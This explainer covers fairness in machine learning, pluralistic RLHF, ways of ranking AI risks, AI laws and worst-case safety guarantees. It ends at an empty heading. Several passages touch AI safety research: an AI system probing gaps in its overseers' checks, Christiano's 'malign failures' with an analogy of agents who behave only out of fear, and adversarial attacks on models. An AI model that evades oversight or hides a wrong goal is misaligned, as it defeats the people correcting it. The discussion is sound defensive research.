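The mole model's error rates are 2% for light-skinned patients and 12% for dark-skinned ones. Its developers could equalize them by adding random mistakes for light-skinned patients until their rate also reached 12%. This would be *levelling down*, which makes some patients worse off and nobody better off. The model would still pass a test for equal error rates, which measures only the difference between groups. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) points out that parity metrics don't distinguish between closing a gap by helping one group and closing it by harming the other.

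*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) repeats an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which ten people each need 5 units of a resource to survive, but there are only 40 units. If the units are shared equally, each person gets 4 and all ten die. Giving 5 units each to eight people could save those eight.

Maximin aims to help the worst-off, but it doesn't solve the problem because it ignores everyone else, even when helping them wouldn't hurt the worst-off. Suppose the mole model's developers can't get the error rate for dark-skinned patients below 12%. Maximin then treats a 2% error rate for other patients as no better than 12%, because the highest error rate is 12% either way. Similarly, in Frankfurt's example, if survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the lowest utility is 0 whether two people die or ten.

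*Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off, as one version of the difference principle does. Under leximin, 12% and 2% is better than 12% and 12%, and saving eight people is better than saving none. Power means need no tie-break as long as *p* is finite and utilities are positive, because raising one person's utility without lowering anyone else's always raises the score.

Leximin still allows large losses for better-off groups in exchange for tiny gains for the worst-off. It ranks error rates of 11.9% for both groups above rates of 12% and 2%, and it still ranks model A above model D. By contrast, the power mean ranks D above A until *p* falls to about −64.

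### When people disagree about good answers

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. They usually use one reward model for everyone. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer 1 nine times out of ten, and the other 20% belong to a group that prefers answer 2 just as often. The pooled data show a 74% preference for answer 1, but they don't show that one group usually prefers answer 2.

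In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proved that a single reward model must serve a group with distinctive preferences poorly, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group's share of the population shrinks. They also tested this with two groups of users with different preferences, simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equally large, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, it was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

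Their alternative learns a separate reward model for each group without requiring data on who belongs to which group. The program assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned users, and repeats. It then trains the language model in steps. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to increase that reward.

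On one pair of groups, the maximin model beat the original language model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Ordinary training on data with a ten-to-one majority gave 55.1% and 45.1%, but that comparison favors the maximin model, which seems to have been trained on an even mix of users. Ordinary training on an even mix gave 56% and 52%. The maximin model did better than this for both groups on all three pairs tested, but most of the differences were only one to three points. With 50 test prompts, the margin of error on each figure could be about 14 points.

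Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without separate reward models. Their method, a relative of group DRO, gives each group a weight that grows with its past losses. They tested it on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small model. Compared with ordinary preference training, it lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. They expect little benefit when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and they warn that maximin can reduce average performance.

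Two features make the test easier than it sounds. The prompt names the country, so the model can give Nigerians and Japanese different answers instead of finding one that suits both. The training data also treat each country's most popular answer as the right one, so people who disagree with most of their compatriots gain nothing.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that maximin training struggles with the small groups it is meant to protect. The paper repeated a MaxMin-RLHF experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. Once the minority made up less than about 20% of the population, its results fell well behind the majority's, because the minority's reward model had too few examples to learn from. The paper's own method learns features of good answers from all groups' data and uses each group's data only to weight those features,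 which improved win rates by up to 20%. *MPO* (2025) objects that MaxMin-RLHF is unstable to train and computationally demanding, and proposes combining preferences after training.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply welfare functions to the earlier decision of whose feedback to collect. In their simulations, an AI system guesses most people's preferences, and the budget covers checking only 20% of the comparisons with the people themselves. Each person's utility depends on how accurately the resulting data represent them. An exponent like the *p* above controls how much priority the worst-represented get.

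Changing that exponent from 1 to −5, with everything else the same, improved the score of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. Being better at spotting the AI system's mistakes mattered much more, and put that tenth's score 3.2 to 4.6 points above its score under the best competing method. After training on the data, four welfare settings gave results within 0.13 points of one another on every measure.

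The likely reason is that people's scores were already close together, whereas the choice between average and maximin matters most when some people are far behind. In one collection, the average before any checking was about 82% and the worst-represented tenth averaged 77%. By the paper's formula, an exponent of −5 gives someone at 77% only about a quarter more weight than someone at 82%. By contrast, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the population raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points.

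Developers can also sometimes avoid choosing between average and maximin welfare. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that present a range of reasonable views, models that adopt a requested perspective and models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. None of these has to give a single answer that suits everyone. But a model still needs a common policy on matters such as which requests to refuse.

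### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, compared the rules people chose for an AI assistant when they did and did not know how the rule would affect them. Their five online studies recruited 2,508 people, of whom 2,101 remained after comprehension checks. Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees from fields of unequal quality. They chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which helped the people with the best fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Some participants chose before they learned which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

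In the initial study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). Two larger, preregistered replications found a much smaller effect, with odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. The effect also appeared when participants knew that the other players were computer programs. The final study, which called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of their results, found no significant difference. This suggests that the wording matters, although the study's 235 participants were too few to rule out a modest effect.

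The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the first large replication, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now lose by that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. In the initial study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice predicted what they chose far better than their attitudes to risk did. But they explained their choices afterwards, and people who have just chosen to help the disadvantaged are likely to call that fair.

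The experiments show that hiding people's positions makes them less selfish, but they don't settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. Participants had only two options, and neither was the guaranteed minimum that most groups chose in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments. The stakes were also low, with a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50 in the initial study.

### Institutions and single algorithms

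Rawls meant the difference principle to apply to a society's basic institutions, and it isn't clear that a company's algorithm counts as one. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some scholars include only institutions with legal power to coerce, while others also include those that profoundly affect people.

Applying maximin to each algorithm separately can also leave the worst-off with less overall. Suppose a city uses one system to plan buses and another to schedule clinics. Each system can either give the northern and southern neighbourhoods 3 units of benefit apiece, or give one 9 and the other 2. Maximin selects the equal option both times, so each neighbourhood gets 6 in total. If the bus system had favoured the north and the clinic system the south, each neighbourhood would have received 11.

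This example depends on a different neighbourhood losing each time. If both systems would favour the north, the unequal options leave the south with 4, which is worse than the 6 it gets under maximin. The objection is weakest where the same people do badly in system after system, the pattern that worries researchers who study structural disadvantage. City officials could also avoid the problem by evaluating the systems together.

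Another reply is that some algorithms work like institutions. A program that set every household's taxes and benefits would be much closer to what Rawls had in mind than a film recommender is. But its effects would also depend on housing, wages and other systems, so its designers would still have to consider those.

Fairness researchers can also defend priority for the worst-off without relying on Rawls. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the right pattern of distribution depends on the context and the people affected. They see group fairness metrics as a check on whether a system's departures from the ideal fall more heavily on some groups. An engineer who wants the highest average benefit could also use this check.

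### Maximin over people and over futures

Fairness researchers apply maximin to people, while safety researchers who plan for the worst case apply similar reasoning to possible futures. The two approaches can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a good future and a bad future are equally likely. A cautious policy gives Ann 10 units of benefit and Bob 2 in both futures. A bold policy gives each of them 10 in the good future and 3 in the bad one. Maximin over people favours the bold policy, because the worst-off person's expected benefit is 6.5 under it and only 2 under the cautious policy. Maximin over futures favours the cautious policy, because the total benefit in the bad future is 12 under it and only 6 under the bold policy.

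To apply maximin to people, researchers must assume that they can compare benefits between people and that they have listed the right groups. They must also accept that a small gain for the worst-off can justify larger losses for others.

To apply maximin to futures, safety researchers need a reason to set probabilities aside, such as an opponent who will choose the outcome or a loss so terrible that no gain could make up for it. They also need at least one option that avoids the worst outcome. If human extinction is conceivable whatever people do, maximin ranks every option equally. Leximin doesn't reliably break the tie, because the number of futures, unlike the number of people in a society, depends on how someone describes them. For example, extinction in 2040 could be one future or twelve, one for each month. Researchers can get around this by limiting which futures they consider, or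 by limiting the probability of catastrophe instead of ruling it out.

The two adversaries also differ in that Cousins's Angel is imaginary. A designer can find the game useful without believing that anyone will be sent to live in the worst position. But a safety researcher who assumes that an AI system will look for gaps in its overseers' checks is making a prediction, which evidence about the system's behavior can support or weaken.

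## Ranking AI risks by total expected harm or by who bears it

Governments, charities and researchers can't work on every AI risk at once, so they need a way to rank them. Maximin doesn't help if extinction is possible whatever anyone does. Many people in AI safety instead rank risks by *expected harm*, multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. Critics in AI ethics object that the total leaves out who suffers the harm, who caused it and whether anyone is held accountable.

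Suppose a charity can pay for one of two programmes. Programme A repairs biased medical software and is certain to save 10,000 lives. Programme B lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so B saves 8,000 lives in expectation, slightly fewer than A. But B's expected benefit is far larger than A's once the charity also counts the people who might be born if humanity survives.

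### Why very large stakes dominate

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how large that future could be. He calculated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even if only biological humans ever lived there, with about 10 billion around each star.

This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew a different conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 1% of the whole future, so it would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want the largest total of well-being should put reducing existential risk first. (An existential risk threatens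 to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to ruin its potential permanently.)

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made a more cautious estimate that leaves out space settlement. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and it stays habitable for another billion years, the number of future lives is

$$\frac{10^{9}\text{ people}\times 10^{9}\text{ years}}{100\text{ years per life}}=10^{16}$$

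Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) is then worth 100 million lives. Programme B is worth ten billion lives, a million times as many as programme A.

The calculation assumes that future lives will usually be good, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or whether the person already exists. Bostrom also considered dropping the last assumption and counting only people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short, by perhaps 40 years each. He called reducing the risk "very important but not completely dominating" in this case, since the loss is comparable to those from poverty and disease.

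Some people who give great weight to the far future also reject his ranking. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future have a similar expected value.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

With 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, a project that has one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction has an expected value of 10,000 lives, the same as programme A. But no evidence could distinguish one chance in a trillion from zero, and the project might be just as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it. Anyone who follows expected value consistently has to give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one, which philosophers call *fanaticism*. Some accept this. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead concludes that people should maximize expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities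 and high stakes.

Bostrom's 2013 paper understated an expected value by a factor of ten billion without affecting its conclusion, which shows how little the exact numbers matter to such a ranking. He estimated 10<sup>52</sup> lives for a future full of digital minds and gave that figure a 1% chance of being right. He then valued a risk reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at 10<sup>20</sup> lives. A reader who tried to repeat the calculation asked for help in the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*. On Bostrom's own figures, the answer is 10<sup>50</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup> lives.

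People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several per cent or more reply that this worry doesn't apply to them, because several per cent isn't tiny, and householders insure against fires that are much less likely. In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10% to 20% for all existential risks this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, though he added that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. If the risk from AI were 5% and a set of safety rules cut it to 4%, the rules would save an expected 80 million people already alive, so the argument for them wouldn't have to rely on the far future.

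This reply works better for governments than for individuals. The choice of an action should depend on how much it changes the risk, and one person's action can change even a large risk by only a tiny amount. If one donor's gift lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, it would save an expected 0.8 lives among people now alive. The donor might still give, just as people vote in elections that one vote is very unlikely to decide, but would be relying on a tiny probability after all.

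It is also hard to be confident that a risk is tiny. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, and the true risk is 1% if it does. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake. Bostrom uses this argument, which he credits to Toby Ord and colleagues, against dismissing risks that look negligible. The argument doesn't show that any particular risk is as high as 5%.

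Much of the current argument is about how likely catastrophe is. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputes two works from that year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he reads as saying that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Critics of these works think the estimates are wrong, so they can object without a theory about tiny probabilities.

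### Claims that a larger total does not cancel

Suppose faulty software makes a benefits office cut off 1,000 disabled people who qualify for support. Ranked by expected harm, their losses count for less than a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction. The claimants can answer that the office has wronged them and owes them money, and that helping other people doesn't pay the debt. Rawls similarly complained that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse-off, doesn't fully meet the complaint, because 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would outweigh the claimants even if each claimant counted a thousand times as much as anyone else.

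A safety researcher can reply that the people an AI catastrophe would kill also have claims, although nobody can name them yet. A company that gambled with everyone's lives would wrong those people, who would include the disabled claimants. This reply is strong for people already alive, but weaker for people the catastrophe would prevent from ever existing, because they would never be there to have a complaint.

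Critics also distrust the estimates. A company that warns its product might end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful, and perhaps that only experts like its own staff can manage it. Bristow and colleagues note that corporations can use stories about uncontrollable AI for financial gain whether or not the stories are true.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres take this criticism much further. They trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do, to a group of ideologies they named with the acronym TESCREAL. The group includes transhumanism, which favours enhancing people with technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that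 the thinking behind this drive has roots in Anglo-American eugenics. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" helps their builders evade accountability. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks with workable safety tests instead of building a system that can do everything.

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is very informative. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true, and a forecast of catastrophe may be right even if it suits the forecaster. Low estimates can be self-serving too, since a company that wants to avoid regulation gains by dismissing both catastrophe and bias. But the recommendation about defined tasks doesn't depend on the history. As many safety researchers would agree, engineers can test a system for reading X-rays against a list of things it must do,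 but no such list exists for a system meant to do everything.

### The dispute over the 2023 pause letter

The two ways of ranking risks came into public conflict in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Within days, more than 2,000 people had signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

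Gebru, Bender and two other co-authors of *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply on March 31, 2023. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argued that hypothetical risks from "powerful digital minds" were drawing attention away from existing harms, including the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Gebru and her colleagues wanted people already affected, such as immigrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatized by filtering violent content, to have a say in the rules.

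They supported the letter's call for watermarks and other ways of telling real media from synthetic media, which their own paper had proposed. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make decisions about AI, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money shouldn't either.

Much of the dispute was about responsibility. Gebru and colleagues objected to describing AI as though it acted by itself, because that shifts blame away from the companies that build and sell it. An expected-harm calculation doesn't include blame, so a thousand deaths count the same whether an asteroid or a company's negligence causes them.

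A *Nature* editorial that June similarly urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, counts the editors among critics who want to push the question of existential risk aside or into the distant future.

### Keeney's result: equal risks and larger disasters

People who care about how harm is distributed may also have to accept a greater chance of a large disaster. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved a version of this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Each of the four two-person cases below has one expected death. Three of them come from Sarin's *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (1983).

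| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Ann is certain to die | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One toss picks who dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One toss decides for both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The first two rows show Keeney's conflict. Separate tosses give Ann and Bob equal risks but also create a 25% chance that both die. If Ann is certain to die, the risks are as unequal as possible, but they can't both die.

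The general argument takes only a few steps. Let *u*(*y*) be the value of an outcome in which *y* people die. Suppose Ann and Bob face independent risks of *p* each, and someone shifts a risk of ε from Bob to Ann. The chance that both die falls from *p*² to (*p* + ε)(*p* − ε), which is *p*² − ε². The chance that neither dies also falls by ε², so the chance of exactly one death rises by 2ε². The equal arrangement therefore has a higher expected value only if

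$$u(0)+u(2)>2u(1)$$

Anyone who satisfies this condition would rather toss a coin between no deaths and two deaths than accept one death for certain. Keeney calls this attitude risk prone. A person averse to catastrophes has the opposite preference, so nobody can consistently have both attitudes under Keeney's assumptions.

The conclusion depends on those assumptions. The risks must be independent, and other things, such as the benefits people get from the risky activity, must be equal. The value of an outcome must depend only on how many people die, and the chooser must maximize expected value.

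Independence fails in the table's third row, where a single toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies. They face equal risks, but they cannot both die. John Broome used the same case to challenge the assumption that only the number of deaths matters. Under that assumption, the toss is no better than choosing Ann outright. His objection resembles the one Diamond raised about the kidney.

In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich say that the result's reliance on independent risks limits its relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend it to linked risks. In the earlier example of a shared server, a failure that harms all 1,000 users at once adds no more to expected harm than separate faults would, but it makes a disaster far more likely. Designers worried about disasters would therefore usually gain more by making failures independent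 than by making risks unequal.

Equality of outcomes can also be a poor guide. In the last row of the table, Ann and Bob always have the same outcome, so the row gets the highest possible score on Sarin's measure of equality after the event, as extinction would. In Sarin's worked example, the last row becomes the best of the three equal-risk arrangements once equality of outcomes has more than a quarter of the weight given to deaths. This kind of equality helps nobody, whereas most fairness researchers want equality because it helps the people who are worst off.

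A 1982 technical note, also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, found that most people preferred the certain death of one unidentified member of a population to independent risks that add up to one expected death. The certain death rules out any chance of several deaths, so this preference is evidence of catastrophe aversion. It is little evidence against caring about equality, because if the victim could be anyone, everybody's risk is equal in both cases.

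### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Experiments can partly test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

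Participants saw five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much the outcomes would matter.

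The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12 increase was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

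In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction (*P* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, these ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Together the experiments make a large, consistent distraction effect on public opinion unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one.

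These experiments also measure only part of what critics worry about. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Participants can also rate one risk highly without lowering their rating of another, so concern for both can rise together. But a parliamentary committee with ten hours for AI, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to take time or money from one subject to give more to another. A better test would track budgets, hearings and new laws.

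Public campaigns may be more effective when they focus on present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when campaigns talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They say that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public action.

### What three laws count as a risk

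The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, draws on both ways of ranking harm. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This resembles expected harm, but the Act doesn't specify how to combine the two. When the European Commission considers extending the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, it also has to assess whether a harm could affect many people or fall disproportionately on a particular group.

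California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets a casualty threshold of more than 50 people for a single incident. One incident that killed 51 people could exceed it, but a hundred separate incidents that killed 40 people each would not, despite causing 4,000 deaths in total. The law thus treats catastrophes as a special category, regardless of who the victims are.

By contrast, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, colour or disability. Harm to one person was enough to meet this definition. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination.

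On May 14, 2026, before that law's original duties had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that it drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination and the risk assessments attached to it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from a privacy advocacy group, lists the duty of care as also removed. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the new law still addresses discrimination by voiding contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory acts.

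The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but it isn't clear when the state will be able to enforce it. LawFuel reported in June that a court order linked to a lawsuit by the AI company xAI suspends enforcement of both the old law and the new one. The suspension lasts until 14 days after the court decides a request from xAI, which the company will make only after the state finishes its detailed rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. The state's attorney general has also promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations," according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce.

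Federal pressure explains Colorado's retreat more directly than attention to catastrophic risks crowding out attention to discrimination. LawFuel attributes the repeal partly to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. In July, two months after the repeal, a federal proposal still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

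### Disagreements about probabilities and about values

The charity's choice between programmes A and B helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. If only people now alive count, B prevents more expected deaths whenever it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1.25 in a million. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count as well, B needs to lower it by only one in a trillion. Two people who agree that the true reduction lies between these figures can still disagree about whether possible future people matter, which forecasts cannot resolve.

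If B's effect is well above 1.25 in a million, population ethics hardly matters to the comparison. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* similarly argues that when people's estimates of the size of the risk, or of how easily anyone can reduce it, differ by a factor of ten or more, those estimates explain most of their disagreement about cost-effectiveness. How likely catastrophe is, whether AI failures would happen together and whether warnings about extinction take money from other work are questions of fact, though some are very hard to answer.

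Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. They include whether to act on tiny probabilities, whether to accept unequal risks to avoid a larger disaster, and whether obligations to people already wronged come before a greater benefit to others. The 2023 dispute involved both kinds of disagreement. Gebru and colleagues called the letter's risks hypothetical. Better evidence of danger could change their minds about that, but it would give them no reason to stop holding companies responsible for what their products already do.

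## Whether worst-case guarantees can be had, and at what cost

How much a safety programme can lower the risk of catastrophe depends partly on whether engineers can guarantee anything about an AI system's worst behaviour. In the replies to Shlegeris's essay on worst-case thinking, one reader wrote that worst-case problems are often much simpler to think about than realistic ones. Another answered that in machine learning they are usually impossible to solve. Both can be right, because they had different problems in mind.

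### The best worst case and an acceptable one

The easier problem is the one that maximin solves, finding the option whose worst case is best. The harder problem is to find an option whose worst case is good enough, or

$$\text{a }\theta\text{ such that }\ \ell(\theta;x)\le\tau\ \text{ for every }x$$

where *x* is any situation the system could meet and τ is the highest loss anyone would accept. Looking for the best option is *optimizing*, and looking for an acceptable one is *satisficing*.

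Optimizing for the worst case can be easy because one situation decides each option's score, but the best option may still be terrible. If three bridge designs would collapse in winds of 40, 50 and 60 miles an hour, the third has the best worst case, but nobody should build it where storms reach 90. Satisficing the worst case, which means keeping the loss within a set limit in every situation, is at least as hard as keeping the average loss within the same limit, because the average can't exceed the highest loss.

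No-free-lunch theorems show that a learning method can have the best achievable worst case and still be unacceptable. Suppose a model has learned from labelled photographs and must answer yes or no about ten new ones. If the old labels reveal nothing about the new ones, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible sets of right answers, and one of them makes all ten of the model's answers wrong. This is true of every learning method, so none has a better worst case than any other. Averaged over the 1,024 sets, every method gets five answers right, which is no better than guessing.

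The theorems apply when researchers assume nothing about the world, so researchers can avoid them by making assumptions or by accepting a weaker guarantee. A commenter suggested aiming for low *regret*, which compares a method with the best of several alternatives. For example, a program might receive predictions from ten forecasters before making each of 10,000 yes-or-no predictions. A standard method gives each forecaster a weight, lowers it after each mistake, and follows a forecaster chosen at random with probability proportional to weight. For any sequence of outcomes, its expected number of mistakes is at most about 107 more than the best forecaster's. But if the best forecaster is wrong 4,000 times, the method's expected number of mistakes could be about 4,107, which may not be acceptable.

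Researchers can also limit the guarantee to certain actions. If a model that screens photographs of moles refers every patient to a doctor, it will never call a melanoma harmless, whatever the photograph. That guarantee is easy to prove, but the model is useless. When there is a safe fallback, such as referral, the open question is how useful a system can be while still meeting the guarantee.

### Christiano's three routes

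In 2018 Christiano described three ways to improve worst-case behaviour. He cared most about malign failures, in which a system works competently towards the wrong goal. He thought all three methods were much more likely to work if developers had an overseer significantly smarter than the model being trained. He hoped to build such an overseer by giving people AI assistance.

*Adversarial training* uses a second program to search for inputs that make the model fail, then trains the model on what the search finds. Some failures may take too long to find. If finding the *N*th failure took 2<sup>*N*</sup> seconds, the 25th would take more than a year and the 35th more than a thousand years, yet these failures could still occur in the real world. Developers can help the adversary by letting it alter the model's internal computation as well as its inputs, but an adversary with too much control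 can make any model fail. If the search finds nothing, there may still be failures that this adversary missed. A commenter added that even if training removed every failure, developers would struggle to know it.

*Verification* could establish more, because it aims to prove that no input leads to bad behaviour. One simple technique tracks ranges instead of single values. If part of a network computes max(0, 2*a* − *b*), with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Over many layers, though, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful.

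A proof also needs an exact statement of what counts as bad, and nobody has one for "catastrophe". Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the standard and proving that a faster model meets it. A commenter objected that verification might have to consult the slow model far more often than training does. Christiano replied that verification might add little to the total computation if the property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task is hard, and the commenter agreed that the extra computation isn't always an obstacle.

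*Transparency* means looking inside the model to see how it reaches its answers. Christiano imagined aliens who breed people to solve mathematical problems. From behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that people always solve such problems faithfully, but if they could read minds, they might discover that people do so only because they expect to die otherwise.

Christiano argued that a malign failure requires intelligence, which a model acquires only in the parts of it that are used during training. People could therefore look for signs of the failure while the model handles its training data, without considering every possible input. The commenter thought this would add safety without guaranteeing it, since nobody can be sure of seeing every failure. Repeated repairs could make matters worse by removing the failures that people understand and leaving the others. Christiano advised anyone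 without great faith in their methods to treat a single discovery of a malign failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

The best measurements of adversarial training's downsides come from image recognition. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that for some tasks, no model can maximize both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. In their example, one strong clue matches the right answer 95% of the time, while many weak clues are nearly useless separately but over 99% accurate when combined. An attacker can't reverse the strong clue, but can shift every weak clue slightly so that together they indicate the wrong answer.

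Some inputs have a strong clue that points to "yes" and weak clues that point to "no". In ordinary data, the right answer for these inputs is almost always "no", and they make up 5% of the "no" cases. Under attack, 95% of the "yes" cases have this pattern. A model with a 1% error rate on ordinary data can answer "yes" to such inputs at most 20% of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.05), so under attack it is right at most 19% of the time (0.95 × 0.2). A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

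The theorem doesn't show that every task is like this. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could even improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robustly trained image models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

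| Dataset | Permitted change per pixel | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps out of 255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps out of 255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Some of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of exactly the same design, the robust models' ordinary accuracy was on average 4 to 14 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and type of attack. The newest robust models in the comparison date from 2024.

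Accuracy under attack has improved considerably since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reported 46% on CIFAR-10 against a different attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research suggesting that with larger models and more data, accuracy would rise to about 90% and then level off, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. Larger language models, by contrast, have not consistently been more robust.

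None of these percentages is a guarantee. The 75.28% comes from a standard set of four attacks, and a better attack could lower it.

### Who pays for robustness

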